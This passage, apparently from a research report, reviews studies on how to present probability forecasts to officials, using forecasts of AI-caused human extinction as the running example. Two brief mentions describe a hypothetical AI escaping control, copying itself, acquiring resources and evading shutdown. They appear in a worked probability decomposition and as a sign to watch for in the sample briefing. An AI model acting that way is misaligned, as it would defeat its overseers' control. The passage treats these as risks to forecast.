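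Vivalt and Coville also found that people respond more sensibly to precision when they see the number of people studied instead of a margin of error. Nakajima (2021) found that American state and local education officials prefer larger studies, and studies from places like their own, but have no preference for experiments over observational research. A briefing should therefore include the number of forecasters who took part. But a large number can reassure officials too much, because adding forecasters doesn't correct an error they all share.

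### Numbers and words in security decisions

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff described the plan's chances as "fair". According to a history quoted by Friedman (2018) in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, readers misunderstood the word, and 16 years later one of the generals involved was still troubled that he had not insisted on figures. Intelligence agencies have nevertheless often preferred words, partly because they fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage leaders to take risks.

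*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested that fear on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and on members of the public online. In one scenario, some participants read that intelligence analysts thought it "likely" that hostages were in a compound in Syria, and "very likely" that special forces could rescue them if so. Others read "65 percent" and "80 percent" instead. Everyone then rated their support for the mission from 1 to 7. Other scenarios involved a drone strike and aid to local forces, and the researchers varied how promising each scenario looked.

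| Participants | Scenario | Change in support when they saw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| Some of the same officials | Hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.92 |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |

Numerical probabilities did not make officials more supportive of risky action in any scenario overall. In the hostage scenario, they made two separate groups of officials more cautious, and the second group also became more willing to wait for more information, by almost a point on the seven-point scale. One significant result among the first group's nine scenarios could easily be due to chance, but finding it again in the second group makes it more believable.

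Participants who saw numbers may have been more cautious because the numbers implied worse odds than the words did. Participants given words saw them on a seven-step scale, but may not have interpreted them as the researchers did. An earlier review, which Friedman and colleagues cite, found that people took "likely" to mean about 69 percent, "very likely" 85 percent and "unlikely" 16 percent. On those readings, the mission had a 59 percent chance of saving the hostages and a 16 percent chance of killing or wounding civilians. The numbers implied a 52 percent chance of success and a 35 percent chance of civilian casualties.

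Either way, the experiment is evidence against withholding numbers for fear of recklessness, and the difference in readings is a reason to supply them. David Budescu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the UN climate panel's probability terms. In samples from 24 countries, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and printing the numerical range beside each term helped. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) later presented new scales built from data on how people interpret each term. Readers understood these better than the scales of the climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

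Words are especially poor at distinguishing small probabilities. On the seven-step scale in the hostage experiment, "remote" covers 0 to 14 percent. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI, the AI experts' 3 percent and the most worried experts' 12 percent would all be "remote". The climate panel's scale is finer, with "exceptionally unlikely" for up to 1 percent and "extremely unlikely" for up to 5 percent, but a reader who doesn't know the scale could hardly tell which phrase means the lower probability.

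### What happens when officials make the estimates

Having to state probabilities as numbers can make officials less accurate. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in numbers had average errors, measured by Brier score, 14 percent larger than those who chose among seven verbal terms. Those who used numbers chose the extremes of the probability scale too often. The gap in errors shrank to between 6 and 8 percent when the researchers interpreted the words differently, and among the more accurate half of officials it could have been due to chance.

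Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, has since collected more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that these officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. The officials were similarly overconfident in numbers and in words, so switching to words would not fix their overconfidence.

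Officials made more accurate judgments after two minutes of training in which they read about their predecessors' overconfidence. Their average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials without the training. Both groups did worse than someone who answered "50 percent" to every question, which would have scored 0.250. The surveys measured quick intuitions, and Friedman does not treat them as a measure of finished intelligence analysis.

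This training could mislead officials who apply it to extinction. An official who learns that events colleagues rated 10 percent likely happen a third of the time may assume that a 0.38 percent chance of extinction is also far too low. That suspicion would be reasonable about a colleague's quick guess on a ceasefire, but colleagues' errors aren't evidence that the median of 88 superforecasters who spent months on the subject is too low. Trainers should include some questions about very rare events, so that officials also practise recognising when a tiny probability is appropriate.

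### Whether a range lowers trust

Forecasters may want to hide their disagreement in case it makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) examined this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some participants saw a single figure, such as an unemployment figure. Others saw the figure with a range, or with a statement that it was uncertain and could be higher or lower. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test during the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure for how many older patients needed hospital care.

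The table gives the changes in trust compared with a single figure, in standard deviations (how much people typically differ from one another).

| | Figure with a range | Figure with a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, four online experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source, four online experiments | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
| Trust in the number, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 |
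| Trust in the source, 12 countries | −0.04 (could be chance) | −0.09 |

Giving a range reduces trust slightly, but less than a vague caveat does. In an experiment on the BBC website, including a range in a real news story had no detectable effect on readers' trust. People's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures, which is encouraging for a subject as disputed as AI.

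Most of these figures describe the present, so Kerr and colleagues ran another experiment with 2,309 people in Britain, some of whom read a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the coming week, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range did not lower their trust in the forecast or the forecasters. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. Older research was also mixed. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, about a third of people in one study of environmental risks thought a range made the government seem less competent.

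The top of the COVID-19 range was about three times the bottom. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ranged more widely, from almost zero to 12 percent or more. Readers may be much less forgiving of a spread that wide, especially when it comes from two groups that disagree rather than from one group admitting the limits of its data. The studies support showing the spread in numbers instead of writing "these estimates are highly uncertain", which gives an official almost no information.

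Trust also depends on what happens after a warning. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes kill more people in areas with more false alarms; a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Many false alarms made them trust the advice less. A small cut in false alarms made no significant difference to their decisions, but adding the probability of frost improved those decisions. Most alarms about extinction will also be false, and stating a probability with each warning should protect trust better than waiting until a warning is nearly certain. However, the volunteers learned the outcome every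 night, and long-range forecasts can't give policymakers such quick feedback.

### Asking for 0.4 percent, and presenting it

The way a question asks for a small probability can change the answer by orders of magnitude. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college-educated members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds of "1 in" some number and gave examples of other rare events. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. By comparison, superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differ only eightfold.

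The institute changed two things at once, so the gap could come from the odds format or from the examples. People answering in percentages may treat 1 percent as the smallest reasonable answer, while people who have just read about lightning strikes may pick odds in the same range. Either way, most of these respondents probably had no settled estimate before they were asked, so officials should give little weight to polls of the public's extinction estimates. Tournament participants had months to think and gave figures as low as 0.0001 percent, so they did not treat 1 percent as a minimum, but the format may still have affected them.

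Karger and colleagues suggest two ways to make such estimates more reliable. A forecaster can name the death toll that has only a 1 percent chance of being exceeded, and then the toll with a 0.1 percent chance. Or the forecaster can split the event into steps, so that no single probability is very small. For example, a 10 percent chance of a dangerous AI, a 20 percent chance that it escapes control if it exists, and a 20 percent chance that it then kills everyone multiply to 0.4 percent. Each later probability must assume that the earlier steps happened. A forecaster who forgets this and gives 5 percent for both later steps gets 0.025 percent, a sixteenth as much.

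Organisers could also ask the same person for a probability both as a percentage and as "1 in X" odds. If someone answers 5 percent and then 1 in 15 million, they have contradicted themselves, and organisers can ask them to reconsider. Karger and colleagues recommend similar checks for people who think a war somewhere in the world is less likely than a war in one particular region.

A writer can accurately present the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as about 4 in 1,000, about 1 in 263, or, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, about 1 in 20,000 a year. Applied to today's population, it is 30 million expected deaths. Readers will not find these versions equally serious. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) found that people judge a medical risk to be larger when it is written as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". A briefing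 that compares two forecasts should therefore use the same denominator for both, such as 4 in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000.

### Who is speaking, and the temptation to exaggerate

A briefing should disclose a forecast's funding and the forecasters' affiliations, because an official may reasonably ask about them and may feel misled on learning of them only after reading the forecast. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, funded the report by Karger and colleagues, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied extinction risks, published it. Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament also had links to effective altruism. These ties don't show that anyone distorted an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute has taken money from a grantmaker that worries about AI, yet it published superforecasters' estimates that many people in the effective altruism community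 considered far too low.

Forecasters who care about a danger may also be tempted to round up its probability. Karger and colleagues would keep forecasts neutral even if policymakers ignored every risk below 1 percent. They call this separation of accuracy from advocacy a "firewall".

The argument for overstating the risk has some force. If officials treat 0.38 percent as zero, they will ignore 30 million expected deaths when given an honest forecast, and a forecaster who says 1 percent might lead them to a better decision. People who think disaster is close will also care less about forecasters' reputations in 2050.

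Exaggerated forecasts can lead officials to count caution twice. Suppose a policy breaks even at a risk of 1.5 percent, but an official decides to act at 0.5 percent because they consider a missed disaster three times as bad as a false alarm. If forecasters have already tripled their estimates for the same reason, the official will unknowingly act when the original estimate is only 0.17 percent.

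The 1 percent threshold is also only a supposition. Congress asked for an asteroid survey to address a much less likely threat. A forecaster who fears that 0.38 percent will go unnoticed can truthfully make this persuasive comparison without changing the estimate.

Karger and colleagues make a prediction that researchers could test, which is that people who consider catastrophe imminent will be more likely to overestimate risks, to deny doing so deliberately, and to want scoring rules that punish underestimates. They also propose a way to reward honest persuasion. Teams would earn credit for an explanation only if it made its readers' forecasts more accurate:

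Credit = reader's squared error before − reader's squared error after

If a reader moves from 20 to 40 percent and the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.36 and the writer gains 0.28 points. If the event does not happen, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.16 and the writer loses 0.12 points. An alarming but misleading argument would lose points. Scoring requires a known outcome, so the method could test arguments about AI's progress by 2030 but not arguments about extinction.

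### Stories, indicators and trees

Officials often find a story easier to use than a number. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose combining the two. Planners would write several scenarios of the distant future, identify near-term events that would make each more plausible, and ask forecasters how likely those events are. Karger and colleagues give the example of AI disrupting office work by 2040. In 2015 experts chose three early signs of this, looking for events closely linked to the outcome but not to one another.

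A scenario can also distort the probability it is meant to explain. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, mostly professional analysts, about the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14 percent for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other group gave 0.47 percent for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down, although both events together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, and forecasts of extinction lie in the same range of probabilities. Organisers should therefore collect a probability for the outcome before they show anyone a scenario leading to it.

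In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers the objection that discussing extinction distracts people from those harms. However, the participants were members of the public rather than officials, and the experiments did not test probabilities.

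Conditional trees are another way to connect a distant risk to near events, and Karger and colleagues proposed testing them on policymakers in randomised trials. They expect officials to update faster on a tree whose branches lead to clearly different forecasts than on a poor tree or a miscellaneous set of questions. In their invented example of a good tree, the first question is whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030. If it is, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is 8 or 20 percent, depending on economic growth, and if it isn't, the chance is 1 or 5 percent. The poor tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the result doesn't change any of the later forecasts.

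A better trial would check whether the good tree moved officials closer to the truth, rather than how quickly they updated, because a vivid but misleading tree could also change minds quickly. It would use old trees whose near-term questions have resolved and recruit officials who don't know the answers. It could also borrow from Vivalt and Coville by asking officials to divide real money before and after seeing the tree.

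### A sample briefing note

This note presents the tournament's result on extinction from AI to an official with two minutes to read it.

In a 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters (generalists with good records on short-run questions) gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent, or about 4 in 1,000, for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Twenty-nine AI experts gave a median of 3 percent, or 30 in 1,000. The chance of an asteroid impact that threatens civilisation is about 0.3 in 1,000 per century. Estimates also varied within each group. A quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero, and a quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more. Much of the disagreement was about whether an AI could kill everyone, including people in remote places. Accuracy on near-term questions has not shown which group is right. The experts were volunteers, and about 42 percent of the experts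 in the whole tournament had attended events run by a movement that treats AI as an urgent danger. Which group is right matters for policy measures that are worth their cost at 3 percent but not at 0.38 percent. One sign to watch for is a finding by independent testers that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world.

| Choice | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
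| Numbers instead of "very unlikely" | Ho and colleagues found that readers misunderstand official terms, and Friedman and colleagues found that numbers did not make officials reckless | The hostage scenario used probabilities of 35 percent and above |
| The spread in figures, with no general caveat | van der Bles and colleagues and Kerr and colleagues found that ranges cost less trust than vague caveats | Their ranges were much narrower |
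| The number of forecasters | Vivalt and Coville found that people respond better to sample sizes than to margins of error | Large groups can share an error |
| The same denominator throughout | Pighin and colleagues found that "1 in X" makes a risk seem larger | They studied medical risks |
| One sign to watch for, with no story | Tversky and Kahneman found that a plausible cause inflated analysts' estimates | Officials may remember a story better |
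| A familiar rare risk for comparison | The Forecasting Research Institute's odds question suggests that people lack a feel for tiny probabilities | The comparison itself may sway the reader |

The note includes the sentence about the experts' ties for fairness, since none of these experiments tested such a disclosure. The sentence could lead some readers to dismiss the experts' 3 percent estimate altogether. A researcher could test this by giving officials the note, with the sentence removed for half of them, and comparing how much weight each half puts on the estimate.
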